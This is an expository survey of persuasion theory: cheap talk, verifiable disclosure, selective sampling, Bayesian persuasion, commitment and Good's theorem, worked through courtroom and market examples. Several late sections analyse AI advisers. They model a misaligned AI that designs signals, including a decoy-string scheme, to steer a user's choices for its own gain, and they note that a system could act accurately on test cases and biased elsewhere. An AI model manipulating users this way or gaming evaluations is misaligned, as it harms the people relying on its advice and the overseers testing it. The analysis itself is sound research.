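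Take the five qualities again, and suppose the seller has proof only half the time. When he has none, the product's expected quality is 3. If sellers who can prove a 1 or a 2 stay silent along with those who have no proof, the average quality behind silence is

$$\frac{0.5\times 3+0.1\times 1+0.1\times 2}{0.5+0.1+0.1}\approx 2.57.$$

A seller with a 2 prefers that price to 2, and a seller with a 3 prefers to prove it, so the unraveling stops there. If the seller has proof 90% of the time, the price for silence is about 1.71 and only those with a 1 keep quiet. Unless sellers always have proof, a seller who knows his product is a 1 gains by hiding it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point with a product test that is occasionally inconclusive. The seller of a bad product says nothing, and the buyer can't tell him from a seller whose test was inconclusive.

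The buyer may later find out that the seller was hiding something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Suppose the buyer learns independently that the quality is at most 2. A seller who stays silent can then expect only about 1.33, so one who can prove that the quality is 2 now does so. His proof shows her that the quality is better than she feared, but also that he had been withholding evidence.

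In the courtroom, let the prior be 60%, and let the prosecutor have conclusive evidence, one way or the other, with probability $q$. He files proof of guilt when he has it and is silent otherwise. After silence, the judge's probability of guilt is

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.6(1-q)}{(1-q)+0.4q}.$$

The numerator covers guilty defendants about whom he has no evidence. The denominator covers everyone about whom he has no evidence, plus the innocent people whose innocence he could have proved. The fraction is at least one half when $q$ is at most 1/3. In that range the judge convicts even when the prosecutor is silent, so she convicts everyone and her payoff is 0.6, no better than if she had ignored him. If $q$ is higher, she acquits after silence and convicts only when he proves guilt, which happens in a share $0.6q$ of all cases. Her payoff is then $0.4+0.6q$.

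The prosecutor's conviction rate therefore drops from 100% to about 20% as $q$ passes 1/3, and rises only to 60% when he always has evidence. He would rather the judge think he knows little. Kamenica describes a related result: if a sender publicly chooses how much he will find out, and can then disclose or withhold what he finds, the outcomes are the same as in Bayesian persuasion, where the sender commits to a reporting rule.

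A sender's knowledge is therefore not in itself a threat to the receiver. An adviser that has obviously read every relevant document can't plausibly claim to have found nothing, so its silence is informative. Silence protects the sender when the receiver can't tell whether the sender has looked.

### When the sender picks the best of what he found

So far the sender has had one piece of evidence to show or hide. A sender who can search widely will have many, and the receiver may not have time to read them all. Milgrom also showed that if the buyer can take in only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which he shows her the $k$ most favorable. She then assumes that everything he left out was no better than the worst item he showed.

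How much a buyer can learn from the test results a seller shows her depends on how many he had to choose from. Suppose a good product passes any given test with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, and the buyer thinks good and bad are equally likely. The seller shows her three passes.

If he ran only three tests, each pass multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Three passes multiply them by 3.375, which brings the probability to 77%. If he ran more tests and picked three passes from the results, she has learned only that there were at least three:

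| Tests run | Chance of three passes to show, good product | Chance, bad product | Probability the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 54.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 50.1% |

With twenty tests, almost every seller has three passes to show, so a buyer who knows there were twenty still puts the chance that the product is good at about 50%. A buyer who thinks there were only three tests puts it at 77%. Suppose that, as in the shop, she gains 1 from a good product and loses 2 on a bad one. She buys, expecting to gain 0.31, but loses 0.5 on average, even though every test result the seller showed her was genuine.

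Even a small suspicion should make her much more cautious. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the seller ran three tests and a 10% chance that he ran twenty. After three passes, her probability that the product is good should be 65%, not 77%, and she shouldn't buy, because she needs to be two-thirds sure. The 10% matters so much because sellers who ran twenty tests nearly always have three passes to show, while sellers who ran three seldom do, so seeing three passes makes it more likely that he ran twenty.

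She would be much better off if she knew the number of tests and he could show as many results as he liked, because unraveling would then apply again. If he showed only three passes out of twenty tests, she would infer that the other seventeen had failed, and her probability that the product was good would fall to about 0.3%. If he had twelve passes, he would show them all, and her probability would be 84% after she allowed for the eight failures.

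### Why a wide search can help the receiver

Selection doesn't always destroy information. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared an evaluator who sees $n$ random results with one who sees the best $n$ of a larger number $k$. In their main model, each result is the true quality plus a random error, and the evaluator knows both $k$ and how the errors are distributed.

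Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single random result is off by about 1 in either direction. The best of twenty results is too high by 1.87 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.53. An evaluator who knows that it is the best of twenty can subtract 1.87, and her estimate will be nearly twice as precise as one based on a random result. As the number of results $k$ grows without limit, the best result alone reveals the true quality exactly.

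With exponential errors, which are usually small but occasionally very large, selection has the opposite effect, because the best result is more likely to be one of the extreme errors. If a single result has a standard deviation of 1, the best of twenty has a standard deviation of 1.26, so the evaluator learns less from it even though she knows how the seller chose it. Di Tillio and colleagues identify one distribution, the Gumbel, for which selection makes no difference. The best of $k$ results is higher by $\log k$, and the evaluator can subtract that amount and lose nothing. Selection helps her if large errors are rarer than under the Gumbel distribution and harms her if they are more common.

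These theorems are about measurements on a continuous scale, where a better product gets a higher best score. The best result on a pass-fail test is a pass, whether the product is good or bad, so once every seller has searched widely enough to find three passes, the buyer can't use them to tell the products apart.

Di Tillio and colleagues apply their results to a medical researcher who tampers with a trial. He knows how each patient would do without treatment, and he gives the new treatment to the healthiest and leaves the sickest untreated. If health is normally distributed and the treatment has the same effect on everyone, an evaluator who knows what he did learns more than she would from a randomized trial. An evaluator who believes the trial was randomized will attribute to the treatment the difference in health that already existed between the two groups.

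In another version of the model, the sender chooses $k$ in secret. The evaluator can't see how widely he searched, but in equilibrium she infers it from his search costs. If searching costs little enough and the errors are normally distributed, she does better with his single best result than with any number of random results she could pay to examine. He searches widely to impress her, and she discounts his result accordingly, so part of his effort is wasted and she gets a more precise estimate. By this reasoning, a receiver could benefit from a sender who can search extremely widely.

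But the evaluator has to know how many results the sender chose from. Suppose she believes a result is the best of three when an AI has picked it as the best of a thousand. If the errors are normally distributed, she will subtract 0.85 standard deviations when she should subtract 3.24, and will overestimate the quality by about 2.4.

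## What can a sender gain by designing the evidence in advance?

In Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor decides what to investigate before he knows the result, and he can't hide or alter it. He wins more convictions under these constraints than he could with any other form of communication.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor's best investigation always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" otherwise. Out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these rates, so after a report of "guilty" she puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or one half, and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.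 A perfectly accurate investigation would have led to only 30 convictions.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least one half, so at least half the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. This argument doesn't depend on how the prosecutor communicates. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game. So 60 convictions is also the limit for a prosecutor who knows everything about the defendant and the judge, as long as the judge has the right prior and updates correctly.

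If the judge needs a 90% probability of guilt, the prosecutor can win at most 30/0.9, or about 33, convictions. To stay within that limit, the investigation must wrongly report fewer than 5% of innocent people as guilty. So a judge who disagrees with the prosecutor more often gets a more informative investigation, whereas in the flood wall example more disagreement meant less communication.

The solution assumes that the judge convicts when she is exactly indifferent, but the prosecutor loses little without this assumption. If he aims for a 51% probability of guilt, she strictly prefers to convict, and he still wins 58.8% of cases. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff generally doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties. In models with finitely many states and actions, this holds if every action the receiver might choose is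 uniquely best at some belief.

### Reading the answer off a curve

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method works for other problems too. The sender chooses a set of posteriors, and how often each occurs, that average to the prior. His payoff depends only on this choice, and for any such choice there is an investigation that produces it. He therefore doesn't have to search through all possible investigations.

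Let $v(\mu)$ be the prosecutor's expected payoff when the judge's posterior probability of guilt is $\mu$. Its graph is a single step, at 0 for every $\mu$ below 0.5, where she acquits, and at 1 from 0.5 upward, where she convicts. If he gives her no information, her posterior stays at the prior of 0.3, so his payoff is $v(0.3) = 0$.

If he splits her belief between two posteriors, his average payoff lies on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph, directly above the prior. He therefore wants the line that is highest at 0.3. It runs from the point (0, 0) to the point (0.5, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. If we draw the best such line for every possible prior, we get the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upward. Here it is

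$$V(\mu)=\begin{cases}2\mu & \text{if }\mu\le 0.5,\\ 1 & \text{if }\mu>0.5.\end{cases}$$

The sender's best payoff is the height of this envelope at the prior. He gains from persuasion only where the envelope is above the original graph, which here means any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5.

The ends of the line also determine the investigation's reporting scheme. The judge's posterior must be 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. Innocent defendants reported as guilty make up half of that 60%, or 30% of all cases. Since 70% of defendants are innocent, the investigation must report "guilty" for 3/7 of the innocent defendants.

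Whether the sender should say nothing, tell everything or do something in between depends on the shape of $v$. Suppose his payoff is $\sqrt{\mu}$, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. At a prior of 0.3, silence gives him 0.55. Full disclosure gives him 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3. If his payoff is $\mu^2$, silence gives him 0.09 and full disclosure still gives him 0.3. In general, silence is best when the curve is concave, like the square root, and full disclosure is best when it is convex, like the square. The engineer with the flood wall falls into the convex case, because any uncertainty he leaves the town with hurts him as much as it hurts the town, so if he could commit, he would report $\theta$ exactly.

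The prosecutor's graph is neither concave nor convex, so his best scheme lies between revealing nothing and revealing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender benefits from designing the evidence whenever there is something he would want the receiver to know and a small change in her belief would not change her action. The second condition almost always holds when she has a finite number of actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that under the sender's best scheme, the receiver takes the action he likes least only when she is certain it is right. For instance, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, because evidence revealing that guilt would have won the prosecutor another conviction.

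The same mathematics also has uses unrelated to deceit. Kamenica describes a model by the economist Edward Lazear in which police want to stop drivers from speeding. Suppose there are 100 miles of road and 20 officers, who can each patrol one mile. Drivers obey the limit on any mile where the chance of meeting an officer is at least 40%. If the officers choose their miles at random from the whole road, the chance is 20% everywhere and drivers speed everywhere. If the officers always patrol the same 20 miles, drivers slow down only there. But if they pick 20 miles at random each day from a known stretch of 50, the chance within that stretch is 40%, and drivers obey the limit on all 50 miles.

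The curve also shows how much a sender gains by knowing the receiver's threshold. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge is equally likely to require a 50% or a 70% probability of guilt. He can build a case that reaches 50% for 60 defendants in 100, but it has only an even chance of persuading her, so it wins 30 convictions on average. He can build a case that reaches 70% for only 43 defendants in 100, but it always persuades her, so he would choose the stronger case. If he knew her threshold, he would win 60 convictions when it was 50% and 43 when it was 70%, or about 51 on average. Knowing the threshold would therefore gain him between eight and nine convictions in every 100 cases.

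The graph is easy to draw with two states but not with thousands. Kamenica reports a result by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is, in general, harder than the standard hard problems of computer science. However, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal scheme if the receiver will follow a recommendation that is only slightly worse for her than her best action.

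### Many receivers

Economists usually call the problem information design when there are several receivers, or when the designer is a planner rather than a player. If all the receivers see the same message, the problem is much the same as with one receiver. It becomes harder when the sender can tell each receiver something different and either the sender's payoff depends on the combination of their actions or each receiver's best action depends on what the others do.

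A sender can gain much more by sending each receiver a private message. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote, and each wants her own vote to be correct. With one public report, the prosecutor still wins 60 cases in 100. With private reports, which the other judges don't see, he can tell all three "guilty" in the 30 guilty cases. As before, each judge votes to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least one half, so she will also accept "guilty" in up to 30 innocent cases. This gives the prosecutor 90 false reports to distribute among the three judges. He needs only two votes per conviction, so he can convict 45 innocent people and win 75 cases in 100. With 101 judges, he would win about 89.

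Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a general way to analyze such problems. They describe the set of all outcomes that could arise under some distribution of information among the players, and call these outcomes Bayes correlated equilibria. A designer can then pick the outcome he likes best, assuming the players will go along with it even if they could settle on another equilibrium. Kamenica points out that the same set is useful to someone who doesn't know what information the players have, because it includes the worst case.

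### What happens without commitment

The prosecutor's scheme relies on the investigation reporting 40 innocent people as innocent, even though he would prefer a "guilty" report in each case. If he could change the reports, they would be cheap talk, and his conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

The prosecutor can still win 60% of cases if he can conceal the result but not forge it, provided the judge knows which investigation he ran. He also has no reason to keep investigating after he sees the result. A report of "guilty" already gets him a conviction, and a report of "innocent" means the defendant really is innocent, so more evidence wouldn't help.

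Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of senders who can commit. Major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A company that offers a limited trial version of its software lets the buyer see both the test and its result. A school can commit to a coarse grading policy even though it knows how good each student is.

Many senders can commit only partly. In the game of Fréchette and colleagues, for example, the message follows the announced rule only with probability $\rho$. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a version with any finite number of states and actions, and call this probability the sender's credibility.

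In the courtroom, suppose the laboratory is independent with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the prosecutor makes it report "guilty". The judge will still convict on a "guilty" report if at most 3/7 of innocent people get one, whether through tampering or test error. If $\rho$ is 0.8, tampering alone gives one innocent person in five a "guilty" report. The prosecutor compensates by commissioning a more accurate test, which wrongly reports only 2/7 of innocent people as guilty when the laboratory is independent, and he still wins 60% of cases. He can keep doing this until $\rho$ falls to 4/7, when the test has to be perfect. If $\rho$ falls any further, even a perfect test can't offset the tampering, and he wins no convictions.

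Lipnowski and colleagues find that some loss of credibility can also help the receiver. In their main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 2, 1 or 0. A large investment earns it 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns it 3/4 or −1/4. It therefore invests 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, invests 1 if the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise invests nothing. The outcomes in the leader's best equilibrium are:

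| Chance that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

When the bank is fully independent, the leader designs its report so that a good one raises the firm's probability that the economy is good to 3/4 and a bad one lowers it to 1/4. The firm invests 2 after a good report and 1 after a bad one, and earns no more than it would with no report. When the chance of independence is 2/3, the firm would no longer believe that good report, because the leader might have dictated it. The leader therefore has to commission a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. The firm then sometimes learns for certain that the economy is bad and invests nothing, which saves it money.

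The judge gets no such benefit from distrusting the prosecutor. The prosecutor's "innocent" reports already reveal the truth, so he has no more bad news to disclose in exchange for being believed. The leader's bad report, by contrast, still hid information the firm could use.

According to Lipnowski and colleagues, sudden collapses like these can occur at some prior and level of credibility whenever commitment helps the sender at all. But they rarely occur at full credibility, so a sender who is almost certain to keep his word usually does almost as well as one who is certain to.

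### Can an AI system commit?

Researchers who apply these models to AI disagree about whether an AI sender can commit. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that it can. In their model, AI companies with different aims each commit to a conversation rule, which specifies how their system will continue any conversation. Either the user knows the rules before she starts talking, or she evaluates the systems and then chooses one. The paper's example of such a commitment is deploying a language model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). Its results on competition, which a later section covers, build on this assumption.

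Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their experiments because they think language-model advisers usually can't commit. The model gives its advice after seeing the relevant facts, and it can't bind itself to an externally verified signaling policy.

A sender can commit even if it has already seen the facts. Kamenica notes that a school may know its students' abilities before it chooses a grading policy. With a large student body, all that matters is that employers know the policy. A language model's weights and instructions likewise determine the probability of each reply to each input before any question arrives. In that sense, every deployed model has a signaling scheme, even if nobody has worked out what it is.

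A fixed rule won't necessarily persuade anyone, though. Suppose a developer trains a system to give whichever reply is most likely to get a conviction. Its weights are fixed, but it will call every defendant guilty, and a judge who knows this will ignore it. To win 60% of cases, the developer has to build a system that correctly reports 40 of every 100 defendants as innocent, even when a false report would have served the developer better. Collina and colleagues mainly treat developers as the senders, and a developer can make this choice during training. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat the model as the sender, and a model that picks its words to suit each case hasn't committed to anything useful.

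The judge also has to know the rule. She could learn it by testing the system on cases where she knows the answer. Suppose she tries it on 100 innocent people and trusts it if it calls no more than 3/7 of them guilty. A system with an error rate of exactly 3/7 would fail this test about half the time. To pass about 97% of the time, the developer would have to lower the error rate to about one third, which would reduce his conviction rate from 60% to 53%. A larger sample would let him keep the error rate closer to 3/7.

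In experiments by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the receiver was a statistical program that learned what each model's messages meant from examples of messages paired with true states. The models tended to report the state plus their own bias, so the program could subtract the bias and recover the state. With a bias of 0.04, the models' median loss was 0.00164. That is almost exactly the 0.0016 the engineer would lose if he could commit to full honesty, and far below the 0.0148 he would lose in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The results show that a receiver who can sample a stable sender can learn more than cheap talk allows. They don't show that the models had committed to anything, since the models might have behaved differently if they had gained by it.

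Sampling works only if the system behaves the same way in real use. A system that recognized test cases could be accurate on those and biased elsewhere. After the user has tested the system, the developer could also change its weights, its instructions or the documents it searches. A user who has her own copy of the weights can at least make sure that they stay the same. However, she doesn't need to be certain that the system still follows the rule she tested. In the courtroom, a report can persuade the judge as long as the chance that it follows the tested rule is at least 4/7, even if the sender dictates all the other reports.

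A harder problem is that she needs cases where she knows the answer, and she may want the AI's advice precisely because nobody else knows. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. It calls a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by tampering with his messages without changing how often each one appears. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every policy is credible. A judge who knows that "guilty" should appear in 60% of reports would notice if it appeared in 80%. The prosecutor could still swap reports between defendants. He would neither gain nor lose convictions by doing so, which means even a slight grudge against one defendant could lead him to swap them. Counting messages wouldn't deter a car dealer who wanted to keep his good cars and sell his bad ones, because he would gain by swapping their labels.

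If the truth comes out later, a public record of accuracy can replace commitment. *Persuasion for the long run* considers a sender who gives cheap-talk advice to a series of receivers, each of whom sees a record of his past accuracy. Keeping him honest with a full record often requires punishments that lower payoffs, even when the receivers can monitor his accuracy perfectly. He can achieve the Bayesian persuasion outcome without those losses if the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings often do.

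## Can a rational receiver be made worse off by listening?

If a receiver knows the sender's strategy, has a correct prior and updates by Bayes' rule, her expected payoff from listening is at least as high as from acting on her prior alone, however clever the sender is. She can always ignore the message and do what she would have done anyway, so she changes her action only when the new one looks at least as good. Because her beliefs are correct, the new action is in fact at least as good in expectation.

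The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing experiments is more general. It shows that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever her payoffs, exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. Silence is a garbled version of any source, so no source is worse for her than silence.

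### The proof

The imperfect forensic test divides 100 defendants into 31 who match, 24 of them guilty, and 69 who don't, 63 of them innocent. If the judge has to give everyone the same verdict, she does best to acquit, and is right in 7 + 63 = 70 cases. If she can choose a verdict for each group, she convicts the 31 and acquits the 69, and is right in 24 + 63 = 87 cases. Choosing separately can't leave her worse off, because she could still acquit both groups.

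The general proof compares the same two quantities. Let $U(a,m)$ be the receiver's expected payoff from action $a$ after message $m$. Then

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_a U(a,m)\;\ge\;\max_a\,\sum_m P(m)\,U(a,m).$$

On the left, the receiver hears the message and then picks the best action for it. On the right, she picks one action for all messages. The right side equals her payoff from acting on her prior alone, because her posteriors average to her prior. The left side is at least as large, because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima (Schwarz, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*).

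The sender's skill affects only which messages the receiver gets and how often, and the inequality holds whatever these are. It therefore covers cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. The two sides are equal when her original action is still one of the best after every message, so she gains from information only if it sometimes makes her strictly prefer a different action.

### The courtroom under all three models

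With a 30% prior of guilt, the three models have very different results for 100 defendants:

| Model | Convictions | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bayesian persuasion | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

A judge who ignores the prosecutor also gets 70 verdicts right. A judge who faces the investigation that best serves the prosecutor reaches a different verdict in 60 cases, but she gains nothing because she corrects 30 errors and makes 30 new ones.

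This happens because whenever she convicts, she would do just as well to acquit. The same is true whenever the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the one she wouldn't take on her prior. The judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal gains nothing either. By herself, she acquits 30 guilty people, with a loss of 0.1 each. With the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, she convicts about 3.3 innocent people, with a loss of 0.9 each. The total loss is 3 in both cases.

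The theorem guarantees only that listening won't make the judge worse off on average. If the defendant is innocent, she is certain to be right if she ignores the prosecutor, but right only 57% of the time if she listens. If he is guilty, listening raises her chance of being right from zero to 100%. She can't tell in advance which kind of case she has. Someone who makes a single irreversible decision on a sender's advice may therefore be badly hurt, even if listening was reasonable.

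The theorem also doesn't protect the people affected by the receiver's decisions. Half the people the judge convicts under the prosecutor's scheme are innocent, and she would have acquitted all of them if she had ignored him. Her payoff counts these convictions only as errors, which are offset by the convictions of 30 guilty people she would otherwise have acquitted. A person who takes an AI system's advice about employees or patients could likewise end up no worse off while the employees or patients are harmed.

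A receiver whose action isn't all-or-nothing does better. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) uses a receiver who can choose any action $a$ between 0 and 1. She loses $(1-a)^2$ if the state is 1 and $a^2$ if it is 0, so her best action equals her probability that the state is 1. At a prior of 0.3, her expected loss is 0.21. If she got the same messages as the judge, her posterior would be 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and her expected loss would fall to 0.15. Any message that changes her belief helps her, because she can adjust her action to it. But a sender whose payoff rose in proportion to $a$ would have no reason to send her these messages, because her average action would still be 0.3.

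### How much would a misaligned AI leave for the user?

The theorem sets a minimum for the receiver's payoff. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) look for a maximum when the sender is an AI that pursues its own goal. In their model, the state is a string of $n$ bits. A human guesses every bit and gets one point for each correct guess. The AI sees the string and gets one point each time she guesses 1, whether or not she is right. It commits to a signaling scheme, which she knows. With a single bit, the model is the same as the prosecutor's problem.

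Let $R_0$ be the number of bits she expects to get right from her prior alone. It is at least $n/2$, since she can guess the more likely value of each bit. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI uses a scheme that is best for itself, she expects to get at most $\frac{3}{2}R_0$ bits right.

The proof begins with a trade-off between the two scores. If a bit is really 1, the human and the AI can get at most two points from it between them, when she correctly guesses 1. If it is 0, they get exactly one, because she is either right or has guessed 1. So if $R$ and $S$ are their expected scores, and $P$ is the expected number of 1s in the string,

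$$R+S\le n+P.$$

If the AI can guarantee itself a high score, the human's score must therefore be limited. One way for the AI to guarantee a high score is to draw a decoy string at random from the prior and show her the decoy and the real string without telling her which is which. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so wherever at least one string has a 1, she puts the probability of a 1 at one half or more and is willing to guess 1.

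If a bit has prior probability $p$ of being 1, the AI can use the decoy to get the receiver to guess 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. If it told her the truth, she would guess 1 with probability $p$. The highest probability it could achieve with any scheme is $2p$, or 1 if $p$ is above one half. The decoy always closes at least half the gap between truth-telling and this maximum. At $p=0.3$, for example, truth-telling gives 0.3, the decoy gives 0.51, and the maximum is 0.6.

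The distance between those two figures is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is also the chance that she gets the bit wrong by herself. Over all the bits, these chances add up to $n-R_0$, her expected number of errors. The AI can therefore get at least $P+(n-R_0)/2$, and the trade-off implies

$$R\le n-\frac{n-R_0}{2}=\frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

So an AI that does the best it can for itself leaves the human with at least half the errors she would have made without it. Since $R_0$ is at least $n/2$, her score can rise by at most half.

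If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can use the prosecutor's scheme on each bit separately. With ten independent bits, each 30% likely to be 1, on average she guesses 1 six times instead of never, and gets seven right either way. She also can't gain much if the bits are nearly independent. If every string is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities, she gains at most $\eta n$ correct guesses, or half a guess when $n$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 0.05.

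When the bits depend on each other, evidence that gets her to guess 1 on one bit can also change her guesses on the others. Suppose there are four bits. With probability 1/4 they are all 1. Otherwise exactly one bit is 1, and it is equally likely to be the first, second or third. By herself, she expects to get 2.25 bits right. The AI could name the real string and one of the other three possible strings, chosen at random, without saying which is real. If the pair includes 1111, she guesses 1 on all four bits and gets 2.5 right on average. If it doesn't, she guesses 1 on two bits and gets 3 right. The two cases are equally likely, so she averages 2.75 right, and the AI averages three guesses of 1.

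The AI can't get the receiver to guess 1 more than three times on average. If her posterior probability of 1111 is $a$, she guesses 1 at most $2+4a$ times, and $a$ averages 1/4. But the AI could also reach three by saying nothing, because the first three bits are each 1 with probability exactly one half, and she may guess 1 when she is indifferent. She would then still get 2.25 bits right on average.

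Yachbes and Tardos found a six-bit example in which her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. The largest possible ratio is therefore between that and 3/2. In this example too, the AI could do just as well by saying nothing, which would leave her at 3.1. Five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so silence gets the AI five guesses of 1, the most it can get from any scheme. Yachbes and Tardos count the best result for her among the schemes that are equally good for the AI, so their figures are upper limits on her benefit. She is guaranteed only the payoff she would get from her prior alone.

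### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on several premises:

- The receiver has a correct prior and knows the sender's strategy.
- She draws the right conclusions from the message and then chooses the best action.
- She can still take every action she could have taken before, and listening doesn't change how well any of them would turn out.
- The message doesn't lead anyone else to act in a way that affects her.
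- The person who acts has the same preferences as the person who decided to listen.
- Listening costs nothing.

People often fail to meet the first two, and later sections cover receivers who are wrong about the sender or can't follow all the implications of what they hear. But reacting too weakly to evidence isn't dangerous in itself. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) study a receiver whose belief moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. They find that persuasion doesn't harm her, because if this partial update is enough to make her switch actions, the correct posterior would favor the switch at least as strongly.

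A receiver may even benefit from underreacting. Suppose the judge moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior, and the prosecutor knows this. To bring her to 50%, he needs evidence that would bring a correct Bayesian to 70%. He wins 43 convictions instead of 60, and she gets 87 verdicts right instead of 70. If she moved less than 29% of the way, even proof of guilt wouldn't persuade her. Pan and colleagues also show that a sender who doesn't know $\alpha$ can learn it from her actions over many rounds while losing little. He starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps, because evidence that is slightly too strong only slightly lowers his chance of persuading her, while evidence that is slightly too weak never persuades her.

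The premise about how actions turn out can fail even if the receiver reasons perfectly. Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. A plot summary that names the villain would spoil it. In another example, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. If you choose unaided, you can expect to get the dollar. If you first read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. Your unaided choice would have been a better guide than the note, but you can no longer use it once you have read the note.

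The proof also assumes that the receiver has an exact probability for everything. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories they consider. Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin, winning 2 on heads and losing 1 on tails. She also knows so little about some claim that she considers any probability between 0 and 1 reasonable for it. A sender truthfully tells her whether "the coin landed heads" and "the claim is true" have the same truth value. Either answer leaves her considering any probability between 0 and 1 reasonable for heads. If she judges bets by their worst case, she now turns this one down, although before listening she would have accepted it and expected to gain 0.5.

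### When other people hear the message

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can destroy opportunities to share risk. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and a flood will destroy one of the two crops, with equal chances for each. If they agree in advance to split whatever survives, each is sure to get 50. But if a free and accurate forecast reveals which field will flood before they agree, the farmer whose crop is safe will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worse than a sure 50 for anyone who dislikes risk.

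Voters can lose in a similar way. In *Persuading voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician designs a public experiment to influence a vote. Under simple majority rule, she can choose an experiment that wins over different majorities depending on its result, which may leave most voters strictly worse off.

Suppose three voters decide by majority vote on a policy that will take 3 from one of them and give the other two 1 each. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so each expects to lose 1/3 if the policy passes. With no information, they all vote against it and get 0. The politician then commissions a study that identifies the loser. The other two now vote in favor, so the policy always passes, and each voter's expected payoff before the study is −1/3 instead of 0.

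As the theorem implies, each voter is right to listen to the study if the others do. If she ignored it and always voted no, the policy would pass only when she is the loser, so her expected payoff would fall to −1. But all three voters would be better off if none of them had heard the study.

If the policy needed a unanimous vote, the loser would always block it, and the study would do no harm. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which most voters prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule. *Persuading Voters*, Zhong's slides on their article, states the stronger result that under simple majority rule, the politician's influence always leaves a majority of voters no better off, even if their preferences are very similar.

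An AI system that advises many people can affect them in this way even if it tells each of them the truth. To find out whether they benefit, we would need to compare what happens when they all use it with what happens when none of them do.

### When the receiver's later self disagrees

Someone who expects to act against her own plans may have good reason to avoid information. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analyzed such deliberate ignorance in 2000. Suppose a person is deciding today whether to learn how harmful an indulgence is. Indulging tomorrow would give her pleasure worth 4 and later cause her harm of either 6 or 12, with equal probability. Today she counts the future harm in full, so she wants to abstain in either case. Tomorrow, when the pleasure is immediate, she will count the harm at only half its value.

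If she stays ignorant, she will expect a harm of 9 tomorrow and count it as 4.5, so she will abstain. If she learns that the harm is 6, she will count it as 3 and indulge, which leaves her 2 worse off by today's standards. If she learns that it is 12, she will abstain. The information therefore leaves her worse off by 1 on average. A seller with good evidence that the harm was only 6 could increase his sales, and hurt her by today's standards, just by telling her the truth.

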